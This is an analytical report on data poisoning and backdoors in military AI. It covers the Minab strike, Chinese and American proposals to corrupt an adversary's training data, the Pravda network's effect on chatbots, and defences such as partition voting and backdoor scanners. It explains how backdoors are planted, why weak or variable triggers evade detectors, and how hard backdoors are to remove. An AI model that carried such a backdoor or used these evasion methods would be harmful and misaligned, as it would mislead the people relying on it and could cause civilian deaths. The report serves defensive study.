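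Two other American strikes in Afghanistan are better documented. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the 2015 attack on a medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike on misidentified people, which killed 10 civilians. Neither is known to have started with a false tip. The 2015 case shows that even a correct no-strike entry can fail to prevent a strike. According to the military's inquiry, the hospital in Kunduz was on the no-strike list, but the gunship had taken off in a hurry without that data. The crew sent the coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there realized in time that they were the hospital's.

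### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Other counts differ somewhat, including the official total, which an Iranian prosecutor lowered from 168 to 156 in April.

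The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. The intended target was an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which the school building had once been part of. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published any findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). Several outlets with their own sources have reported that outdated data was the main cause, but this is not an official finding.

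An analyst could have found the school and seen that the site had changed using only public sources. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency, which summarized CNN's reporting. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* adds that bright murals covered the wall between the school and the base.

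One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards without updating the entry. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns (Kaine, 2026). Each review probably made the entry look more reliable, although nobody has published what the reviewers examined.

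The official data was still in the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and is updated by hand. Its AI-supported replacement, MARS, was years behind schedule, according to Harici, a Turkish news site that also drew on CNN. Better software might have gotten the 2019 note to the people who needed it. But even without the note, both databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use.

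Senior commanders bypassed those warnings, according to Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". Xinhua's summary describes pressure from the Pentagon to supply targets quickly as the war approached. Analysts updated the entries for missile launchers and aircraft first, because these could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many lower-priority entries, some ten years old, stayed unchanged.

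That order of work is defensible if the stale entries are not struck until they are updated, but striking them anyway was a mistake. Suppose that each year 1 percent of the buildings on a list change from military to civilian use. After ten years without updates, about 96 entries in 1,000 would be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), compared with 10 after one year. The true rate for Iranian bases is unknown, but even at a low rate, errors accumulate over a decade.

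According to Newser's summary of a Semafor report, US procedures required that a site flagged as a school be removed from the target list and reviewed again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026) says the Pentagon had made a 90 percent cut to the teams that help build no-strike lists. It is impossible to know whether a full team would have found this school, though the school's website would have given them a good chance.

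The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military broke this duty and that the strike can't be treated as a blameless mistake. A recent picture already existed, so if the accounts of the bypassed warnings are right, the military probably didn't do every feasible check.

### Whether AI played a part at Minab

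Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using AI tools in the campaign to process large amounts of data, according to Amnesty International. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for civilian deaths.

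The evidence suggests that people were mostly to blame for the strike on the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. The school's entry was already wrong in 2019, years before Claude existed, so no AI model in the 2026 campaign could have created the original error.

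An AI system may still have passed the error on. If Maven drew its list of Iranian bases from the official database, it could have ranked the school alongside real bases and matched it with a missile. Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post (2026) whether AI had a role. The military's logs should show which systems handled the entry and whether anyone saw a warning there, but they are not public. Semafor also notes that automation can increase the number of strikes, and so the number of deadly errors, even if each strike is more accurate.

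Pressure to act quickly can also weaken human checks on AI suggestions. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them.

The military has made few visible corrections since the Minab strike. Within a week it had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which showed that the United States had hit the school. Cohen reported that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence, and that Central Command had restricted what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers. Other units still striking Iran therefore could not learn from the interviews. A US official, however, told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that the failures went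 back years and needed more study. The investigators submitted their findings in April. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the November midterm elections. The report does not seem to have been released since.

### How far a target list resembles an AI's data

A target list and a training set can both pass an old mistake on to people who never saw the original evidence. The Belgrade pilots received exact coordinates without the guess about house numbers that produced them. Similarly, an engineer who downloads a labelled image usually gets the label "truck" without the labeller's reasons for choosing it.

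An error in a target database can also carry over into a model trained on it. If an army fine-tuned a vision model to recognise naval bases using labels from the official target database, the Minab school would enter the training set as part of a base. Even if someone later corrected the database, the model would already have learned from the old label.

People tend to trust an entry more as it gets older and more people copy it. At Minab, several reviews left the wrong entry in place, and a later officer could easily have taken them as separate confirmations that it was correct. Language models can make a similar mistake. Metales and colleagues found that some models were much more likely to believe a news report when they saw identical copies of it.

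The number of checks matters less than whether they use different evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and each of three reviewers would catch 80 percent of the errors with independent sources. The expected number of errors left is

50 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4

so all three reviews would usually leave the list clean. If all three reviewers instead compare the entries with the database that the errors came from, they catch none, and 50 wrong entries now carry three approvals each. Something close to that happened in Belgrade. It can happen with AI when a vendor tests a model on images set aside from the same poisoned collection it trained on.

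The comparison is weaker when it comes to repair. Once investigators knew that the embassy had been recorded in the wrong place, they could trace the mistake to particular maps and a particular method, and staff could correct the entry because it was a line that a person could read. A model's weights contain no such line, and the influence of one poisoned example is spread across many numbers that also encode what the model learned from genuine examples, so nobody can simply cut it out. A false report in a retrieval store is much more like a target entry, because a person can read and correct it.

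A wrong entry in a target folder usually endangers one place, while a backdoor in a model could affect every vehicle with the triggering stripe on its roof. But engineers can run the model on thousands of test images in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a target folder. Whether these tests are informative depends on what the engineers compare the model's answers with.

This makes a March 2026 remark by an Anthropic official worrying. The official told Washington Technology that the company's main concern was that it had not validated Claude's ability to compile targeting lists reliably. The official was unnamed and the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so the remark may have been partly self-serving. It also shows only that Anthropic had not confirmed Claude's reliability at this task, not that Claude compiled lists badly. The military may have run its own tests without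 publishing them.

Validating a model for this purpose would require test sites whose current use someone had confirmed independently of the official target database, including some whose use had recently changed. If testers used the database as the answer key, they would mark a model correct for listing the Minab school as part of a naval base and penalize it for detecting the playground.

The errors at Belgrade and Minab are also a poor guide to how often deliberate attacks on the data would work, because the best evidence suggests that they were accidents. An enemy, unlike an outdated record, can adapt to the checks that staff use. It can choose the building that matters most, make the forged report agree with what the staff already believe, and file it when they are busiest. The databases at Minab included a warning that the information was old, but a forged report from the day before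 the strike would not have had one.

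## What adversaries say and do about corrupting data

Chinese military writers and some Americans openly discuss corrupting an enemy's AI data. There is much less evidence that anyone has done it to a military system. The closest known activity is Russian propaganda that turns up in civilian chatbots' answers.

### Chinese writing on "counter-AI warfare"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, treats an opponent's AI as a set of targets. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, an article for the news site Defense One, describe a plan that the official newspaper PLA Daily published that May. It has three parts, and the newspaper recommended carrying them all out at once:

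- **Data:** Feed the opponent junk, slip corrupted examples into its data, and disguise vehicles with coatings and emitters that can even imitate another vehicle's engine vibration.
- **Algorithms:** Craft inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, for instance so that it wastes time on fruitless searches.
- **Computing power:** Attack data centres and communication links with weapons or hackers, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise that ties up the enemy's computers.

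Only the corrupted examples are data poisoning, and only if a model learns from them. Most of the rest is evasion, jamming or destruction. Iran has already tried destruction, with its drone strikes on Amazon's data centres.

In *Research and Enlightenment of Artificial Intelligence Defense Technology*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) at the PLA's Academy of Military Science explain in more technical detail the principles behind four "soft" strikes on AI weapons, which they call pollution, reverse, backdoor and adversarial. Pollution and backdoor strikes would normally involve poisoning. So at least one PLA institute has studied how poisoning works, but it would need to do that for defence too. The paper also recommends better data governance and stricter review of military AI applications.

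None of this amounts to orders. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noted that the PLA had not released official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled warfare. An essay in the military's own newspaper probably reflects ideas that senior officers find acceptable, but it doesn't show that any unit has been assigned to poison American training data.

### The decoys at Zhurihe

The best-known exercise took place at Zhurihe, a desert training ground in northern China. The Blue Force, which plays the enemy in PLA exercises, fired on the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the umpires stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

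According to Singer and Graham, the Red commander spread decoy guns across the range and imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified these as real, and Blue gave away its own positions by firing at them. The account comes from the winning side and does not establish how much of the mistake was due to the software, since a human gunner might have fired at the same decoys.

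The decoys supplied false operational data, which Blue's sensors recorded accurately. Nobody had altered Blue's training data. Singer and Graham write that the PLA is teaching its forces to put "junk or poisoned data" into an opponent's pipeline, but their examples of the PLA's training don't include any poisoning. Most are about seeing through deception. In August 2023, for instance, a drone regiment mixed real and fake targets so that its pilots had to tell them apart.

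They also list Chinese companies that sell suitable products. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics sells equipment that generates false radar targets. Tencent, Qi'anxin and RealAI offer software that attacks a customer's own AI models to find weaknesses or monitors them for tampering. An attacker could use such software to practise, but its main use is defensive. The advertisements are little evidence of what the PLA has bought.

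| What the Chinese sources describe | Kind of evidence | Is it poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted examples in an opponent's data | Newspaper essay | Yes, if a model trains on them |
| Pollution and backdoor strikes | Research paper | Usually |
| Coatings and emitters that imitate other vehicles | Newspaper essay | No, evasion |
| Decoy guns at Zhurihe | Exercise | No, false operational data |
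| Drone pilots sorting real targets from fake ones | Training | No, practice at spotting deception |
| Camouflage, inflatable radars and jammers | Advertising | No, evasion and jamming |
| Software that tests and guards AI models | Advertising | No, mainly defence |

A more recent People's Daily article about AI in electronic warfare, published on 1 January 2026, also discussed decoys. According to Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese media, the article described opponents wasting their firepower on decoys while the real forces moved through gaps in the defences.

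A decoy can still poison a model's training data if engineers later use the sensor recordings for training, with the labels the crews gave them that night.

### What Chinese authors fear for their own data

Some Chinese experts have warned that an adversary could contaminate training data until a military AI system made errors or became unusable. They also pointed out that a larger collection of data is harder to protect. Others argued that deception and the confusion of battle make it hard to label combat data credibly. These arguments come from Bresnick's review of 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, which included a close study of 59 that discussed obstacles.

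China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Much of what it has comes from exercises, and some of its military records are on paper. One proposal is for the PLA to work with commercial firms to process data more cheaply and improve its quality. That might help, but labellers and engineers at private companies could then change the PLA's data, as they can the Pentagon's.

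A commentary in PLA Daily (2020) described AI algorithms built on big data as vulnerable to poisoned data, and treated breaking into a potential enemy's systems as a normal part of war. Lu, Huang and Peng (2024), of China's National University of Defense Technology, proposed measures to protect military data against inputs designed to fool AI.

Bresnick warns that the writers he studied may not know about the PLA's latest systems, and that some probably censor themselves. But they wrote in Chinese for other specialists, so they had less reason to tailor their claims to foreign readers. Their articles suggest that the PLA sees data poisoning as a danger to itself at least as much as an opportunity.

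### Proposals to poison China's AI

China's rivals have made similar proposals. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, calls for an American doctrine against Chinese military AI and lists polluting language models as the first of four approaches. Zhang's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in Taiwan's navy journal, recommends data pollution and tactical deception against the AI the PLA uses in war games. Zhang fears that this AI could work out where Taiwan has hidden the forces it wants to preserve.

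Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in much more detail in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison adversaries' military AI in peacetime. Their drones, for example, would then misidentify American vehicles when a war begins. These are his own views, not Pentagon policy.

Conti thinks the surest way to sabotage an adversary's AI is through an engineer who works on it and has agreed to help, though he also calls this the most difficult and riskiest option. The engineer could add small distortions over months or plant a backdoor. Agents might also work at a university, a military supplier or a repository of training data. Conti's view fits the known breaches at American vendors, where insiders had the most direct access.

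He notes that more than 90 percent of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay after they graduate, which he sees as an opening for intelligence services. This seems to count against his argument, because graduates who stay are not labelling images for the PLA.

### Conti's legal case

Conti relies mainly on Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers covert action. Covert action is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government openly acknowledging its role. The president must approve each action in a written finding and notify Congress. Conti argues that poisoning a foreign targeting model fits the definition. An intelligence agency would lead and the Pentagon would supply technical help, much as several agencies worked together on the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

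He adds that a Pentagon manual lets the department's intelligence staff exploit foreign military technology, and that special operations doctrine already allows secret preparation before a conflict. The manual is weaker support because, as he concedes, it does not define specific cyber techniques, and because studying a foreign system is different from sabotaging it. His argument therefore depends mostly on the covert-action law.

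The laws of war don't formally apply to such operations in peacetime, but Conti would still have the United States follow three of their principles: poison only military systems (distinction), avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality), and act only for a concrete military advantage (necessity). He argues almost entirely from American law and policy, and does not discuss whether the operation would violate the other country's sovereignty, which is probably the first objection that country would raise.

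### The risks of doing it

Proportionality is the hardest of the three principles to satisfy. Conti acknowledges that a poisoned model could misidentify something and cause physical destruction, so he wants triggers that work only in narrow military situations. Experiments don't always achieve that precision. The Dutch institute TNO poisoned vehicle detectors, which then labelled many vehicles as military trucks even when the trigger was absent. An enemy drone with that fault might attack a civilian car.

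The enemy could then blame the United States, perhaps with evidence. Conti raises this possibility and recommends careful targeting and a public information strategy prepared in advance. He also expects some adversaries to keep using a faulty system as long as it still destroys things. In that case, the poisoning would have made a weapon less accurate without taking it out of service, and people near the battlefield would suffer much of the harm.

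Retaliation is another risk. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military and defence-related systems use open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. He concludes that the country should develop offensive and defensive methods together. But a country that depends more than its rivals on outside data might gain more from a shared taboo on poisoning than from competing with them at it. Secrecy makes such a taboo difficult to enforce, though, and rivals might ignore it.

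He also expects the attacker to benefit even if little data is poisoned, because commanders who stop trusting their targeting software may go back to slower human methods. Hershkovitz similarly writes that mere suspicion of poisoning can lead officials to overrule or abandon their AI tools. An adversary might therefore have this effect just by spreading a rumour, and disproving it would require a long and expensive check of the data.

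### The cost to civilian data

Armies and civilians often use the same public data. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They mention that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

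The Iranian example shows why the damage would be hard to contain. Suppose the United States wanted such a model to give Iran the wrong location for a fuel depot. It could plant false maps and articles where the AI company collects its data, but the model would then give the same wrong location to an ambulance driver or an insurance company. The fake ship positions in the Black Sea created a similar problem for merchant crews.

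Poisoning a closed military dataset would harm far fewer bystanders than poisoning public data, but it would be harder because it requires access, perhaps through the recruited engineer Conti describes.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. Hershkovitz counts more than 180 of them. He cites investigations by Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The investigations found over 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Nearly four-fifths of the links were in the Russian edition (922) and the Ukrainian edition (580).

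In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network had published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, asking about each claim in three ways, for a total of 450 answers. About 33 percent of the answers repeated the false claim, 48 percent debunked it, and in the rest the chatbot didn't really answer. Fifty-six answers, or 12 percent, linked to a false story on one of the network's sites.

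Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a later study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Only 5 percent of the answers from the four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The team blamed "data voids", topics with so few reliable pages that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly propaganda.

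The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. That is a good way to test whether a chatbot can repeat propaganda, but it overstates how often ordinary users get it. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits from concern about them.

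Neither result shows that the network changed any model's weights. A chatbot that links to an article has usually found it in a web search, so this is retrieval poisoning. Researchers could test for an effect on training by switching off web search and comparing models trained before and after the network grew. Hershkovitz says the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", but his evidence is the Wikipedia links, changes to the wording of articles, and chatbots that gave no warning about the network. The sources he lists for this case do not include the Harvard study.

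The data-void explanation offers military users little reassurance, because an intelligence analyst is more likely than most people to ask about places that few pages mention. Thousands of pages describe Kyiv, but perhaps eight mention a particular bridge near the front. If an adversary added five false pages, they would make up 38 percent of the pages about that bridge.

Others now seem to be using the same method. In October 2026, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a network of fake local news sites in 14 American states. Researchers believe its creators want AI crawlers to collect the stories so that chatbots will favour certain candidates. The sites have no known link to the Pravda network, and their existence doesn't prove that any chatbot changed its answers.

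"Data poisoning" is also used as a political accusation. China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026), an opinion article, accuses Japanese nationalists of feeding falsified wartime history to language models. It cites a Japanese government system that allegedly uses only source material from May 1947 onwards. Even if that is true, it would be biased selection by the system's owner rather than an outside attack. The article is about public memory of the war and doesn't mention military AI.

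### Whether poisoning is still hypothetical

Hershkovitz, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His four main cases support this only in part:

- **Tay (2016):** Users of Twitter taught a Microsoft chatbot to produce racist and offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. This really happened, but the model learned from strangers in public as it went along, which a military system would be foolish to do.
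- **Wikipedia and a large image dataset (2023):** Carlini and colleagues were demonstrating a weakness and did not catch an attacker.
- **The Pravda network:** The campaign is real, but its effect on training is unproven.
- **Warfarin (2018):** Researchers poisoned a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The recommended dose changed for 75 percent of patients, by an average of about 93 percent. It was a controlled study, and no patient received a wrong dose because of it.

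Two of the four are therefore research, and none involves a military system. Hershkovitz's conclusion is right under his definition of poisoning, which is broad enough to include manipulating public sources that models may later use. But it is not evidence that someone has poisoned a targeting model.

His chapter on military systems describes how poisoned data could hide enemy forces or cause troops to fire on their own side, but it names no incident. Its most vivid example, a sticker that made vision models mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, was an evasion attack on models that nobody had poisoned. Elsewhere he writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other groups working for states. His footnote cites mostly research papers and surveys of attack methods, which are poor evidence that such incidents took place.

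Conti and Defense One would also have had good reason to mention a confirmed case of a poisoned military AI system, but neither does. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because Conti's plan depends on the United States being able to deny it, and an army that found its own targeting model had been poisoned would hardly want to announce it.

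## Defences against false data, and how well they work

Nobody has publicly reported catching an adversary poisoning a military AI system, so researchers have tested nearly all of these defences on attacks that they or their colleagues designed. A defence that stops those attacks may still fail against one its designers didn't think of.

### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

The fullest official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the civilian cyber security agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its intended readers include defence contractors. It recommends that vendors keep a provenance ledger, a signed record of where each item of data came from and who has changed it. Staff would be able to add to the ledger but not rewrite it. Engineers would check its certificate before every training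 run and, if the check failed, stop the run and audit the whole database.

The ledger relies on hashes and digital signatures. The agencies want the original data signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it.

Suppose a labeller marks 50 missile launchers as trucks and signs her work. Every hash and signature in the ledger will be valid, which proves that nobody has changed her labels since, but not that they are correct. The ledger becomes much more useful once someone catches one of the false labels, because the vendor can then list everything she signed, remove it, and find out which models were trained on it. Without the ledger, the vendor would have to recheck the entire dataset.

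Hashes almost completely stop attackers who buy a lapsed web address on an image dataset's list and swap the picture. If the curator publishes a hash of each picture with its address, anyone who downloads the set can discard pictures that no longer match. The check takes little effort, but it also discards pictures that a website has merely resized.

Hashes can't verify most of the web because there is no trusted original to compare it with. For web-crawled data, the agencies suggest looking for consensus, for instance by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. The Pravda network could easily pass such a test because its sites republish the same stories.

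The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier could truthfully sign this without ever having looked for any. A buyer would learn more from evidence that a developer's filters work, such as test results, which the agencies also request. But they admit that filtering data on this scale is still "a best-effort endeavor".

One of their recommendations looks weaker now. They advise adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that adding far more clean fine-tuning data had little effect on a backdoor. Extra clean data should still help against poison that works by shifting an average.

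The NSA and its partners also offer a rule of thumb for monitoring a system in use: gradual changes probably mean that the world no longer matches the training data, and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This should catch clumsy attackers, but a backdoor changes nothing until its trigger appears, and a patient insider could spread small distortions over months.

### Second labellers and outlier filters

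Having two people label every image independently would catch many false labels, but it doubles the cost. A vendor could relabel a random sample instead. Suppose 50 of 10,000 labels are false and a second person relabels 1,000 of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one false label is about

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 percent

That figure overstates the chance of noticing the attack, because honest labellers also make mistakes. If they disagree on 2 percent of images, the sample will contain about 20 innocent disagreements and only five deliberate ones, each of which looks like a slip. The vendor has to sort the disagreements by labeller and vehicle type to see that one person keeps labelling launchers as trucks. If the attacker planted only ten false labels, the chance of sampling any of them would fall to about 65 percent, and the sample would often contain just one.

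The second labeller must not see the first one's answer. Both should also work from a manual that outsiders can't edit, or they may make the same planted mistake. Relabelling doesn't help against clean-label poisoning.

Outlier filters, such as AutoDetect, remove examples that look unlike the rest, but they can miss small changes. They can also remove unusual but genuine examples that may be very important for training a model, such as a picture of a launcher half-buried in snow.

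### Fifty models that vote

Partition voting limits the effect of false data that gets into the training set. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice, and has the models vote on every new image. Each example's content determines its slice, so a false example can affect only one model.

Suppose there are 50 models. Shown a vehicle, 38 vote "truck", 10 vote "tank" and two vote for something else. An attacker wants the answer to be "tank". At best, each false example he adds turns one "truck" vote into a "tank" vote, which reduces the lead of 28 by two. After 13 false examples the vote is 25 to 23, and "truck" still wins. After 14 it is 24 to 24, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, the answer can survive

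⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

added examples, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the top two answers, *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here that is (38 − 10 − 1) / 2 = 13.5, or 13.

The proof holds whatever the false examples look like, so a cleverer forgery doesn't help the attacker. But altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes an example from one slice and may add one to another. The same vote therefore guarantees safety against only six altered images.

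The guarantee covers at most half as many false examples as there are models, so with 50 models it covers at most 25, even if they all agree. An attacker with several hundred false examples could put a few into every slice of the training data, and in the worst case every model would change its vote.

The worst case assumes, very pessimistically, that one false example can control a model. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to teach a model to write gibberish. If each slice needed that many, an attacker would have to plant about 6,500 to corrupt 26 of the 50 models. The defence may well therefore withstand many more planted documents than the proof guarantees.

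Some experimental evidence supports this. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) used a group of 20 language models, which limits the guarantee to ten examples. An attacker then manipulated a tenth of the training data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The strongest attacks succeeded 40 to 48 percent of the time against a single model, but less than 6 percent against the group.

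The price is accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured how many false examples their method could withstand on at least half of the test images:

| Training images | What the attacker may do | Models | False examples withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Add images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | Change labels only | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |
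| Everyday photographs | Add images | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Everyday photographs | Change labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
| German traffic signs | Add images | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | Change labels only | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

More models don't always give more protection. With 250 models instead of 50, the guarantee for everyday photographs fell from nine images to five. Each model was trained on only about 200 photographs, and the models were wrong so often that their votes were split.

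The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then train on every image without its label, and needs labels only for its own slice. This suits a vendor whose images come straight from its customer's drones and whose main worry is a bribed labeller, but not one that also suspects that the images have been altered. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports stronger guarantees against false labels with fewer models, which would reduce the computing the method needs.

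*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that partition voting also works against backdoors, provided the attacker has to poison training data for the trigger to work. The guarantee applies to each input separately, including an image of a launcher with a painted stripe. If 38 models classify it as a launcher and 10 as a truck, 13 false examples can't have produced that result. If the vote is as close as 26 to 24, the software can send the image to a person to check.

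Voting is harder with language models because they write one word or part of a word at a time. A single changed word affects everything after it, so the models have to vote repeatedly. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 small models, each on 100 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The group chose correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the original model without fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would bring the time back down but require much more hardware.

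All 500 models also started from the same pretrained model, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning. A backdoor in the pretrained model could give every model the same fault. Pretraining 500 models separately would avoid this, but no vendor is likely to do that for a large language model.

A defence much better than partition voting may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit.

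### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A buyer often receives a finished model and never sees the training data. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, started in 2020 to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a finished model. NIST trained clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted programs to tell the two kinds apart.

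The final report *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that makes the model switch its answer. It takes much more computing power but did better on larger models.

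In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference to detection.

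An attacker might happily accept a less reliable backdoor, since an agent in daily use gives it many chances to work.

Scanners can also raise false alarms. Clean models pick up shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and a scanner can mistake these for planted triggers. Fixing such a shortcut is still worthwhile, since an enemy could exploit it. But an army that finds one can't easily tell whether the vendor was careless or a spy planted it.

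The detectors also tended to fit the test they were built for, and moving from images to text took teams a lot of new work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. The programme did very little work on models with more than about seven billion weights, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

Microsoft has since built a scanner for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in three steps:

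1. It prompts the model with special markers from its chat format, which can make the model reproduce pieces of its training data.
2. It picks out short strings from these pieces as possible triggers.
3. It ranks the strings by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to set off the backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A model that falsely reported an enemy headquarters in a clinic, using different words each time, would be harder to catch.

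Scanners that rely on memorisation may be unreliable. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to extract the poisoned training data from a model they had backdoored, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean public one. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for prompts where the two models still differ. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also stand out, which can lead an inspector to a trigger nobody suspected.

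They tested this on eight backdoored models with 518 groups of prompts and scored how well the ten most suspicious groups pointed to the backdoor. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.02. But they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. If a trigger were the name of one bridge, an army's test prompts might contain nothing close to it.

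Both scanners need the model's weights. The Pentagon can't scan a chatbot that it reaches only through a vendor's service, so it would have to get the weights or rely on the vendor or an independent inspector to run the scan.

### Removing a backdoor

Defenders may be unable to remove a backdoor even after they find it. TrojAI teams tried further training, deleting parts of the network, and training a new model on the old one's answers. Some of these methods made attacks much less successful without ruining the model, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders still can't be certain a treated model is clean.

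*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests one reason. The researchers built language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, then searched inside them for the cause. They found features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling features elsewhere in the network could suppress the switch. An engineer who deleted only the features that recognise the trigger might therefore leave the behaviour in place.

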